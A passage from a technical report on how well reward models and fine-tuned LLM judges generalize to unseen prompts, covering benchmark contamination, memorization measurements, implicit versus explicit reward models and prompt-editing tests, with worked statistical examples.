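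The published figures are easy to misread because they use two different measures. For the first set they are accuracies, the share of pairs in which the reward model prefers the right answer. For the others they are Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Four answers make six pairs, so a reward model that orders five correctly and one incorrectly has a τ of 5/6 − 1/6, or 0.67, and an accuracy of 0.83. Without ties, accuracy is (1 + τ)/2. The smallest reward model has an accuracy of 0.81 on familiar prompts and a τ of 0.62 on new ones, which is a change in accuracy of only half a percentage point, though it looks much larger.

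All results in the table have been converted to accuracies. They come from reward models trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, without the regularizer that Hong and colleagues propose.

| Reward model | Familiar prompts and writers | New prompts | New writers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
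| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.8% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85.0% | 85.3% | 79.6% | 79.4% |

These reward models did less than one point worse on new prompts, so they can't have depended much on answer templates for particular prompts. They did 4 to 6 points worse on answers written by new models. Hong and colleagues take this as sensitivity to unfamiliar styles, but the answer pairs may also have been harder. The original 17 models ranged from GPT-4 to weak early chatbots, so many of their answers differed greatly in quality. The four new models were all small, and their answers were probably closer in quality.

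The results also don't show that the reward models verified anything. If ArmoRM gives higher scores to responses with certain surface cues, a reward model that learned those cues would agree with it just as often on new prompts.

### Judges for math and knowledge questions

New prompts made a larger difference for LLM judges trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took prompts with known answers from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 competition-style math problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions in subjects from physics to law.

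Nine open language models answered each prompt 20 times. Singh and colleagues then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't succeed by recognizing the better model's style. They dropped a prompt for any model whose answers to it were all right or all wrong, which left mostly problems of medium difficulty for each model.

They also split the answer-writing models into a weak group, whose models got 17–26% of their DeepScaleR attempts right, and a strong group, whose models got 42–50% right. Each judge trained on answers from three models in one group. There were 70,000 training pairs for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

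The judges started out as Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, three open models with 8 or 24 billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote several explanations and verdicts for every training pair, and the verdicts were checked against the known answer. Singh and colleagues trained the judges on these outputs in three ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge learned to imitate the outputs with right verdicts. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to make those outputs more likely relative to the ones with wrong verdicts. The third method combined SFT and DPO.

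The two test sets had about 2,500 pairs each. One used new answers to training prompts, and the other used answers to prompts left out of training. The judge compared each pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it chose the correct answer both times. Random guessing would score 25%, and always choosing the first answer would score 0.

The table shows how many points the DeepScaleR judges gained or lost on unseen prompts. Each judge was tested on answers from the same group it had trained on.

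| Judge | Answer-writing models | SFT | DPO | SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | weak | −2.1 | −4.5 | −4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | strong | −4.2 | −2.8 | −5.9 |
| Ministral-8B | weak | −2.1 | −4.6 | −4.7 |
| Ministral-8B | strong | +0.6 | −5.5 | −6.4 |
| Mistral-24B | weak | −4.7 | −8.0 | −5.5 |
| Mistral-24B | strong | −2.4 | −9.4 | −10.2 |

Seventeen of the 18 judges did worse on unseen prompts, and the largest model had the largest losses. On MMLU-Pro, where Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral-family models, every judge lost about 1 to 4.5 points.

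The contrast with UltraFeedback resembles the e-rater result, in which knowledge of the prompt helped more on the GRE argument task than on opinion essays. Unlike most chat prompts, a math problem has one correct result to remember. The DeepScaleR judges also had more chances to learn it, because their 70,000 pairs came from at most 40,000 problems and they were trained on the data three times.

### Removing differences in difficulty

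A gap between seen and unseen prompts can also arise because the seen ones happen to be easier. The same model before fine-tuning provides a check, since it has had no special exposure to either set. Take an invented example:

| | Seen prompts | Unseen prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained judge | 84% | 75% | 9 points |
| Untrained judge | 70% | 69% | 1 point |

The untrained judge also does slightly better on the seen prompts, so about one point of the gap is due to difficulty. The rest is the estimated effect of exposure:

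(84 − 75) − (70 − 69) = 8 points

Economists call this a difference in differences. It assumes that a difference in difficulty would change both judges' accuracy by the same number of points.

Singh and colleagues report the untrained models' scores, so the same calculation works for their judges. The next table shows the results for the judges trained with SFT and DPO on answers from the strong group. The last column was calculated before rounding.

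| Judge and dataset | Untrained, seen | Untrained, unseen | Trained, seen | Trained, unseen | Effect of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DeepScaleR | 28.4% | 27.8% | 65.2% | 59.3% | 5.2 points |
| Ministral-8B, DeepScaleR | 28.7% | 29.1% | 67.3% | 60.9% | 6.9 points |
| Mistral-24B, DeepScaleR | 37.7% | 38.0% | 81.3% | 71.1% | 10.5 points |
| Ministral-8B, MMLU-Pro | 27.1% | 25.7% | 50.4% | 47.1% | 1.9 points |
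| Mistral-24B, MMLU-Pro | 37.2% | 36.3% | 61.8% | 57.3% | 3.6 points |

The correction changes little on DeepScaleR but removes more than 40% of Ministral-8B's gap on MMLU-Pro. The check is weakest for the smaller models, because an untrained judge that scores 28% is barely better than guessing and might not do much better on easier prompts.

Most of what the judges learned carried over to unseen prompts. Training raised Mistral-24B's accuracy on DeepScaleR by 43.6 points on seen prompts and by 33.1 on unseen ones, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't depend on having seen the prompt.

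The correction also helps when the answers come from new models. After training on the weak group's answers, again with SFT and DPO, Mistral-24B scored 76.9% on that group's answers to seen prompts and 71.9% on the strong group's answers to the same prompts. The untrained model's score also fell, from 41.0% to 37.7%, so about two thirds of the trained judge's five-point drop probably reflects harder pairs. On the strong group's answers to new prompts, the trained judge scored 65.2%.

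### What the judges remembered

The effect of exposure shows that a judge learned something about particular prompts, but not what it learned. It may have learned an answer template. It may instead have memorized the final results, which would work at least as well, because in these pairs the correct response always ends in the right result and the incorrect one never does.

The training encouraged judges to use recalled answers. The labels depended only on the final result, and the judge was instructed to choose the answer that still reached the right result if both had flawed reasoning. The judge may also have learned how to solve the problem from GPT-4o's explanations. In that case, it could be verifying answers to that prompt with a skill that doesn't extend to other prompts.

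A developer could tell these apart with pairs like A and D from the shirt example, which both reach 50 although only A has valid steps.

The test also can't detect whether a judge has memorized individual training examples, because it uses new answers even for prompts from the judge's training data. Verhoeven and colleagues measure this kind of memorization by training many reward models with and without each example.

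### Counting prompts, not pairs

Test sets often contain several pairs for each prompt, and a scorer's results on those pairs tend to be correlated. A scorer that has memorized the final answer gets all of them right, while one that misinterprets the problem may get most of them wrong. Treating the pairs as independent makes the overall result look more precise than it is.

Suppose each test set in the invented example has 2,500 pairs, five for each of 500 prompts. If the pairs were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p would be √(p(1 − p)/2,500), or 0.87 points for the trained judge's 75% on unseen prompts. With m pairs per prompt and a correlation of ρ between the results for pairs on the same prompt, the variance is larger by this factor:

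1 + (m − 1)ρ

For five pairs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, and the standard error grows by √3 to 1.5 points.

The effect of exposure combines four accuracies, so its uncertainty is even larger. If the errors in the four accuracies are independent, the 95% interval around an effect of 8 points is 4.6 to 11.4 when the calculation ignores the grouping, and 2.1 to 13.9 when it accounts for the grouping. An estimate of 4 points would look reliable if the grouping were ignored, but the interval that accounts for it would include zero.

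A developer can calculate a 95% interval for the effect by resampling the prompts. Each resample draws 500 prompts at random from each test set, allowing repeats, and keeps all the pairs for each prompt together with both judges' verdicts. The developer recalculates the effect for each of a thousand or more resamples and takes the middle 95% of the results. This interval accounts for the grouping of pairs by prompt and for both judges grading the same pairs.

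Singh and colleagues give no error bars, and their pairs can share a prompt. If grouping tripled the variance in their data too, the 10.5 points for Mistral-24B would still be more than three standard errors from zero. The 5.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B would be less than two, and the single gain of 0.6 points is too small to be evidence by itself.

### Reasons for a small gap

A scorer that relies on surface cues or internal consistency can do equally well on seen and unseen prompts. The generic e-rater, for example, could grade opinion essays on new prompts by measuring form. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen prompts may also be small because the scorer learned little, so choosing the scorer with the smallest gap can mean choosing a less accurate one. In most of Singh and colleagues' comparisons, SFT produced the smallest drop in accuracy on unseen prompts, which they describe as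 the best generalization. But the Ministral-8B judge trained with SFT was right on only 43.9% of unseen prompts, even though it did 0.6 points better on them than on seen prompts. Adding DPO widened the gap to 6.4 points but raised accuracy on unseen prompts to 60.9%.

Unseen prompts from the same dataset may still be similar to the training prompts. Singh and colleagues tested what the SemEval competition on short answers calls unseen questions, but not unseen domains. A judge trained on competition math could do well on new problems of that kind and still fail on accounting.

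The base model may also have been trained on the "unseen" prompts before the developer turned it into a scorer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as a particular problem with the Qwen2.5 models, and uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. Lambert reports that some models improve on benchmarks after reinforcement learning with random rewards, which should happen only if their earlier training included closely related data. He adds that such contamination is difficult to prove. If the base model was trained equally often on both groups of prompts, accuracy on both will be too high, but the gap between them will stay small.

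### Benchmarks that overlap with training data

Most developers compare reward models on public benchmarks, but these test a model on new prompts only if the prompts are absent from its training data. *RewardBench* (2024), long the most widely used of these benchmarks, reused prompts from existing chat evaluations and warned that some models might have been trained on them.

While the Skywork developers were preparing *Skywork-Reward* (2024), a paper on an earlier series of reward models, the RewardBench team told them that about 5,000 prompts in their public preference dataset might overlap with the benchmark. The RewardBench team's script counted 5,402 contaminated prompts among the dataset's roughly 80,000 pairs, and 445 in the corrected version.

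Developers can cause this kind of overlap without opening the benchmark. Some of RewardBench's prompts come from another test set, LLMBar, and some of LLMBar's come from Alpaca, a popular training dataset. The Skywork developers say other preference datasets have the same problem, especially those with machine-written prompts.

A reward model's score may be too high if its training data includes the test prompts, though the overlap alone doesn't prove it. The training data may contain different answers to those prompts, but familiar prompts helped most of the judges in Singh and colleagues' experiments even though all the answers were new to them. By 2025 the best reward models scored above 95% on RewardBench, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) called the benchmark no longer relevant for comparing them. The paper also noted that GPT-4 had decided which answer was right for some of the harder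 chat prompts, which favors reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* mostly from new material, taking about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. They checked the prompts against 20 common evaluations and found no overlap. The benchmark covers factual accuracy, precise instructions, math, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers.

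Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. This drop doesn't isolate the effect of new prompts, because the format also changed and the new questions were meant to be harder. In the first version, the reward model had to pick the better of two answers. In most of the second, it has to rank one right answer above three wrong ones, so the score expected from random guessing falls from 50% to 25%. A reward model that ranks the right answer above any given wrong one 93% of the time would rank it above all three about 80% of the time (0.93³) if its errors were independent.

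Comparing scores on the two versions gives better evidence of overfitting to the old benchmark. The scores were more closely related for reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves than for models from other developers. Malik and colleagues suggest that other developers may have tuned their models to the first version. But their own models were also trained more similarly to one another, which could produce the same pattern.

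They also tested the usual advice to train on preference data only once. Eight of their 18 best models had been trained on it twice. Repetition may make a reward model retain more information about its training prompts, but it didn't necessarily make the models worse on new prompts.

Scores on the benchmark predicted best-of-n performance on other tasks well, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models that each chose among 16 answers. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Those results dropped sharply when the reward model's training prompts came from a different source than the prompts used in reinforcement learning, and even more when the reward model had started from a different base model than the model being trained. Changing the prompts also changed the answers and labels, so this experiment can't isolate the effect of unfamiliar prompts.

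### Choosing comparisons where reward models disagree

On most pairs of answers, good reward models agree, so a random sample of new prompts says little about which is better. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, look for the pairs on which two reward models differ most. They first rescale each model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1. For reward models A and B and two answers to the same prompt, the discrepancy is:

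D = |[A(y₁) − A(y₂)] − [B(y₁) − B(y₂)]|

If A scores the two answers 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.8, the differences between the first and second scores are 0.6 and −0.4, so the discrepancy is |0.6 − (−0.4)| = 1.0. If both score the first answer 0.2 higher than the second, the discrepancy is 0.

Luo and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from six well-known benchmarks and had a language model rewrite them into more complex versions, to reduce the chance that the reward models had seen them. Five models, chosen at random from a pool of 20, answered each prompt. For each of the 45 pairings of ten reward models, they selected the ten pairs of answers on which the two reward models differed most. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better answer in each of these 450 pairs, instead of in all 10,000. The resulting ranking of the reward models was stable over five runs with different prompts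 and answers, whereas randomly selected pairs gave unstable rankings.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last with 24.9%, although it has the highest score, 84.1%, in Malik and colleagues' table of leading models. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate how well this model handles new material.

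The 24.9% means that Claude usually judged this model wrong on the pairs where it disagreed most sharply with the other nine. It isn't an ordinary accuracy, because the method leaves out the many pairs on which the reward models agree. Claude's verdicts seem sound, since they matched the majority of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 pairs.

The rescaling could distort the ranking, though. If A gives one answer an extremely low score, A's other scores end up squeezed together near 1. The largest discrepancies will then come from B's strongest preferences, and the competition will compare those with near-ties from A.

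The disagreements may also have little to do with whether a prompt is new. In one published example, about a lemming that jumps off a cliff, a Skywork model preferred the shorter of two reasonable answers and Claude preferred the fuller one. A reward model that favors short answers would lose such comparisons on its training prompts too. Repeating the competition on prompts from the reward models' training data would show whether the ranking depends on the prompts being unfamiliar.

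## Finding which training examples a reward model has memorized

A developer can find which training examples a reward model has memorized by training it many times, leaving out different examples each time, and checking how its output on each example changes when that example is left out. The developer can then look for what the memorized examples have in common. The gap in accuracy between seen and unseen prompts can't show either of these things because it is an average over a whole test set.

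### Counterfactual memorization

Counterfactual memorization is how much better a model does on an example when that example was in its training data. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the idea from earlier work on classifiers. For a preference pair, the formula is:

memorization = mean P(right preference | pair in training) − mean P(right preference | pair held out)

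The probabilities come from the Bradley-Terry model, and each mean covers several reward models trained on different random subsets of the data. Here are three invented pairs:

| Pair | In training | Held out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short right answer beats a long wrong one | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| A helpful answer beats gibberish | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| One good answer narrowly beats another | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |

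The reward model gets the first pair right only if it was trained on that pair. It gets the second right either way, because it learned enough from other examples. The third also has a memorization of 0, but the reward model learned almost nothing from it, so a developer should look at both means as well as their difference.

Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small language models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of the documents. About 100 of the 400 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not, so the researchers could reuse the same models to test every document. Unusual texts, such as an announcement in capital letters, had the highest memorization scores, up to about 0.65. Two near-identical news items about stock options scored only 0.04, because removing one left many close copies in the training data.

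Memorization can go undetected in preference data in the same way. If a reward model has memorized what good answers to the shirt prompt look like, removing one pair will change little as long as other pairs for that prompt remain. The memorized answer template can then look like general knowledge.

### What small reward models memorized

Verhoeven and colleagues measured counterfactual memorization on two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots. The first, PRISM, has 57,900 preference pairs. About 1,400 people rated answers from 1 to 100, and the answers to their opening prompts came from 21 language models. The second, the English part of Community Alignment, has 137,000 pairs. Users picked the best of four answers, all from the same model.

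The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 25 subsets of each dataset. Each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from five. They then trained a small neural network to predict the results for each pair. Its inputs were differences between the two answers, such as length, politeness and whether one was a refusal, and information about the users and the models that wrote the answers. They used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the predictions. The features explained 39% of the variation in memorization on PRISM and 33% on Community Alignment.

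Most pairs had high probabilities whether or not the reward model had trained on them. Memorization was greatest where users had strong preferences. On PRISM, the probability for trained pairs rose steadily with the difference between the user's two ratings, while the probability for held-out pairs hardly changed except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a reward model should learn general rules for the obvious cases and reserve memorization for close ones.

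The experiment's design may explain part of this. On PRISM, the training loss included the rating difference, a technique Meta had found to help on clear-cut pairs and hurt on close ones. Community Alignment has no ratings, so the researchers estimated preference strength from how much users who saw the same answers agreed. If two users made opposite choices, no reward model can assign both choices a high probability. Contested pairs would then look poorly memorized regardless of how the reward model used its capacity.

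Reward models also memorized quirks of how the datasets were made. On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which language models had written the two answers. The reward models weren't given the names of these language models, but they learned to favor the styles of the ones that users generally liked. When a user preferred the answer from a less popular model, the reward models did much worse on held-out pairs than on training pairs, so they had memorized these exceptions. This could be one reason Hong and colleagues' reward models lost accuracy on answers from unfamiliar models.

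In the Community Alignment dataset, where a single model wrote the answers, memorization was high for users who had at most finished secondary school. The reward models had no direct information about users' education. Nearly all of these users had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their topics or command of English. The researchers conclude that the reward models picked up this group's traits from its prompts and preferences.

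Unlike the strength of preference, length and compliance mattered more for held-out pairs than for trained ones. The reward models gave higher scores to longer, more complex answers and to answers that did what the user asked, so they had to memorize the pairs where a short answer or a refusal won. On PRISM, the most memorized pairs included ones where the user had chosen a very brief answer, sometimes a single word. A reward model can therefore fit its training pairs well and still score longer answers higher on new prompts, because the memorized exceptions don't carry over.

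### How reliable the measurements are

These reward models were small, and fine-tuning changed only a limited set of added parameters. Fine-tuning this way usually leads to less memorization than full training. A reduced version of the PRISM experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results and slightly more memorization. But Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on held-out pairs was best after one (65% on PRISM, versus 63% after three). Most developers stop after one pass, so their reward models may memorize less.

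Five held-out runs also give a noisy estimate for any one pair. Suppose that the probability for a pair varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error of its memorization is then:

0.2 × √(1/20 + 1/5) = 0.10

A memorization score of 0.55 would stand out. But even if the reward models had memorized nothing, about 1,300 of PRISM's 57,900 pairs would score above 0.20 by chance, assuming normally distributed errors, so patterns over thousands of pairs are more reliable than a list of the most memorized ones.

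Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are only associations. For example, long answers may come mostly from certain language models, which would make the effects of length and style hard to separate. An experiment that changed one feature of the training data at a time would give stronger evidence.

The main limitation for this report's question is that the researchers held out users rather than prompts, to keep a user's preferences from leaking between training and test data. Some Community Alignment users received the same opening prompt, so a held-out user's prompt and its answers could remain in the training data from another user. The study therefore doesn't isolate answer templates.

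### Holding out prompts

To measure templates, a developer can hold out whole prompts and still vary which answers the reward model sees. Suppose each prompt has four answers, divided at random into two pairs. After grouping near-duplicate prompts, the developer assigns each group to one of three conditions in each run: train on the first pair, train on the second pair, or leave the prompt out. Every pair then gets three average probabilities, which might look like this:

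| Reward model's training data | P(right preference) |
|---|---|
| This pair | 0.95 |
| The other pair for the same prompt | 0.70 |
| Neither pair | 0.40 |

The total memorization is 0.55, as in the first example. Seeing other answers to the prompt accounts for 0.30 of it, and seeing this exact pair accounts for the remaining 0.25. The comparison doesn't need a correction for difficulty, because it uses the same pair throughout.

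The 0.30 could come from an answer template, a recalled answer or a real improvement at solving this problem. The developer can investigate by using the same reward models to score specially written answers, such as solution D to the shirt problem, which reaches 50 through a false step. If training on the shirt prompt raises D's score relative to answers with wrong results, the reward model has probably linked the prompt to 50. If scores rise only for answers worded like the training answers, a template is more likely. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of a training example on a different example counterfactual influence.

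The amount of training needed depends on whether the developer wants results for individual prompts or only averages. Each run uses a third of the pairs, so three runs, with every prompt going through all three conditions, take about as much compute as one run on the full dataset. That is enough for an average over thousands of prompts. For individual prompts, 24 runs would give eight measurements per condition and, with the same standard deviation of 0.2, a standard error of 0.10 for each difference. Those 24 runs would take as much compute as eight full runs. By comparison, Verhoeven and colleagues' 25 runs on one of their datasets each used about 80% of the data, equivalent to 20 full runs. However, a reward model trained on a third of the data may memorize differently from the final one.

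### Cheaper approximations

A single training run gives some clues. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recorded the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores after each pass through the data. In most pairs with the largest average differences, the chosen answer was the longer one. This method finds pairs that are easy to learn, but it doesn't show whether the reward model would have ranked them correctly without training on them.

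Influence functions use gradients to estimate how a training example affects the loss on chosen test examples, without retraining. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) tested them on reward models built from Llama-3-8B, using 15,000 training pairs and one GPU. The researchers flipped some labels to favor long or sycophantic answers, and influence functions detected these pairs better than any other method the researchers tried. The method needs test examples that expose the suspected bias, so it is better for tracing a known problem than for discovering a new one. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that influence estimates for neural networks can be fragile.

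*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) describes a way to measure memorization in language models without retraining them. The measure compares how likely a text is after its original opening with how likely it is after other openings. If "John Doe" is likely after many openings, the model need not have memorized any one sentence containing it. On 50 passages, the measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization. It would need adapting for an ordinary reward model, which doesn't assign probabilities to text. The nearest equivalent is to pair an answer with other prompts and compare the scores.

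### How one training step affects other answers

Counterfactual influence requires many training runs, but the effect of a single training step can be calculated directly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, did this for two kinds of reward model. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state of the last token, as described earlier. An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that a language model gives to the answer itself:

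r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

Here π is the language model being trained, π_ref is the same model before training, and β is a constant. The score is high if training has made the answer more likely. Any model trained with direct preference optimization can serve as an implicit reward model.

Suppose that an explicit reward model trains on a prompt x with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻. If the hidden states h stay fixed and only the final scoring layer changes, the score of another answer ȳ to a prompt x̄ changes by:

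Δr(x̄, ȳ) = η g ⟨h(x̄, ȳ), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻)⟩

The learning rate η sets the step size. The factor g = σ(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)) is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and shrinks as the reward model learns the pair. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products.

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the chosen answer's hidden state be (1, 0) and the rejected answer's (0, 1), so their difference is (1, −1). A paraphrase of the chosen answer might have the hidden state (0.9, 0.2). Its dot product with that difference is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so with η = 0.1 and g = 0.5, the paraphrase's score rises by 0.035. The score rises even though the reward model wasn't trained on the paraphrase, because its hidden state is similar to the chosen answer's.

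For an implicit reward model, the formula compares every token of the new answer with every token of the training answers:

Δr(x̄, ȳ) ≈ η g β² [Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁺) ⟨hₖ, hₗ⁺⟩ − Σₖ Σₗ ρₖₗ(y⁻) ⟨hₖ, hₗ⁻⟩]

Each h is the hidden state just before the token in question. The weight ρ depends on the tokens themselves. For token ȳₖ of the new answer and token vₗ of a training answer, it is:

ρₖₗ = 1[ȳₖ = vₗ] − π(ȳₖ in vₗ's place) − π(vₗ in ȳₖ's place) + Σ_w π(w in ȳₖ's place) π(w in vₗ's place)

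The first term is 1 if the tokens match and 0 otherwise, and the last sum covers every token w in the vocabulary. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and one other word 0.1 in both places. The last sum is then 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. If the chosen answer contains "yes," the weight for another "yes" is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42. The weight for "certainly" is 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48. Making "yes" more likely takes probability away from its synonym, so training on an answer can lower the score of its paraphrase.

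### Experiments with new wording

Razin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on prompts that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The chosen answers expressed agreement with words such as "yes" and "sure," and the rejected ones expressed disagreement with words such as "no" and "never." Both kinds of reward model reached 100% accuracy on these answers, even for new prompts. When they replaced the answers with paraphrases, such as "certainly" and "nope," the explicit reward models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

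A test with new prompts alone would have missed this failure, because the same wording worked on every prompt in the dataset.

The researchers also trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, as both kinds of reward model. One set of experiments used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and the other used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of math solutions. The table shows average accuracies.

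| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased answers | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, answers in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
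| RewardMATH | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |

Explicit reward models did better than implicit ones on paraphrases, but paraphrasing lowered both kinds' scores by about the same amount, 6.5 points for explicit and 6.7 for implicit. Translation into French lowered the explicit models' scores more than the implicit models'. So on UltraFeedback, the implicit models' main disadvantage was already present with the original wording. Razin and colleagues argue that ordinary test answers also use different words from the training answers, which would fit their theory. The theory doesn't explain why implicit reward models trained on chat did better than explicit ones on code and on one of the math tests.

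The difference is much larger in the RewardMATH results, where explicit reward models scored 98.8% on RewardBench's math problems and implicit ones scored near chance. This doesn't establish that the explicit models check solutions. They learned from only 1,000 pairs and might be using a difference in style between right and wrong solutions that occurs in both datasets. Their average accuracy on chat and code was 50.5%.

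Another experiment gives better evidence that reward models check answers. Some researchers had suggested that implicit reward models do worse because they must learn to produce good answers as well as judge them. Razin and colleagues showed both kinds of reward model descriptions of ten-point networks, along with proposed routes through them. A correct route had to visit every point once and return to the start, using only existing links. On new networks, the explicit reward models ranked the correct route first 98.0% of the time and the implicit ones 99.3%, although the implicit ones couldn't produce any correct routes themselves. All the routes were lists of the same ten points, so style offered little help, and the reward models had to compare the route with the prompt. They may not have checked every link, since a partial check could also catch a wrong route with several missing links.

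The formula for explicit reward models may also help explain the length bias that Verhoeven and colleagues found. If long answers have similar hidden states, each training pair in which the longer answer is preferred tends to raise the scores of long answers to other prompts. Pairs in which the shorter answer is preferred tend to lower those scores, but if these pairs are in the minority, the reward model can fit them only by using details specific to each pair.

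## Scoring an answer with its prompt removed or swapped

A developer can also test a scorer without retraining it, by keeping an answer fixed, editing its prompt and comparing the scores. If the score depends on whether the answer is right for its prompt, a right answer should score lower once the prompt calls for a different answer. The test only requires querying the scorer, so it also works on other companies' models.

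### Three edits to the prompt

The developer can delete the prompt, replace it with an unrelated one, or change its numbers so that the old answer is wrong. Solution A to the shirt problem is "After the discount the shirt costs 80% of the old price. 40 / 0.8 = 50." If the third edit changes the price after the 20% discount to $60, the right answer becomes 75. The table shows what should happen to A's score.

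| What the scorer has learned | Prompt deleted | Unrelated prompt | Price changed to $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer template | falls, unless the answer reveals the prompt | falls | stays high if the scorer still recognizes the old prompt |
| Recalled answer | falls, unless the answer reveals the prompt | falls | stays high if the scorer still recognizes the old prompt |
| Surface cues | no change | no change | no change |
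| Internal consistency | no change | no change | no change |
| Verification | little change if the answer restates the prompt | falls | falls |

Deleting the prompt is the least informative edit, because solution A already contains the price and the discount. Swapping in an unrelated prompt exposes scorers that ignore the prompt altogether. Changing the numbers in the prompt can also expose scorers that have memorized the old answer.

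Essay scoring programs needed a check similar to swapping the prompt because students sometimes submit a good essay on the wrong subject, and a scorer that measures only form would give it a good grade. *Identifying Off-Topic Student Essays Without Topic-Specific Training Data* (Higgins, Burstein and Attali, 2006) compared the words of an essay with those of its own prompt and of many other prompts. An essay that matched other prompts better was probably off topic. The method needed no graded essays on the prompt, but it checked only the essay's subject.

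Removing the prompt has a precedent in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on about 67% of a well-known dataset, where guessing would get about a third. The people who wrote the hypotheses had often used words such as "nobody" for contradictions, so the classifier could often label a hypothesis without the premise. Researchers call this check a hypothesis-only baseline.

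### Deleting the question from math problems

Xu and colleagues tried all three edits on reward models for math. In the first experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork scored 32 solutions to each question in four sets of problems, ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. They measured the absolute change in each solution's score after each edit. Deleting the question changed the scores least, swapping in another problem's question changed them more, and replacing the numbers with random ones changed them most, especially on the grade-school problems.

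They also used four reward models for best-of-n selection and measured how often the selected solution was right. The table gives averages over four benchmarks. The two Skywork models chose among 16 solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter math model. The two Llama models chose among eight solutions written by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter model.

| Reward model | No selection | Own question | No question | Another question |
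|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 64.4% | 66.5% | 66.1% | 65.4% |
| Skywork 7B, process | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |
| Llama 8B, process | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly judge whether a solution is coherent and that the question matters little. Their most quoted comparison, 66.1% accuracy without the question against 66.5% with it, is weak support for this. Using a reward model that saw the question to select solutions raised accuracy by only 2.1 points over no selection, so a model that became useless without the question could have lost only about that much. The solutions to the grade-school problems were already right 95.7% of the time before selection, which left little room for improvement.

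The Llama results are a better test because selection improved accuracy more, which leaves more room for deleting the question to make a difference. Selection with the outcome reward model improved accuracy by 10.4 points with the question and 7.4 points without it. Across the four reward models, selection without the question kept between 71% and 93% of the improvement. So the main finding still holds, although the loss from deleting the question is no longer negligible.

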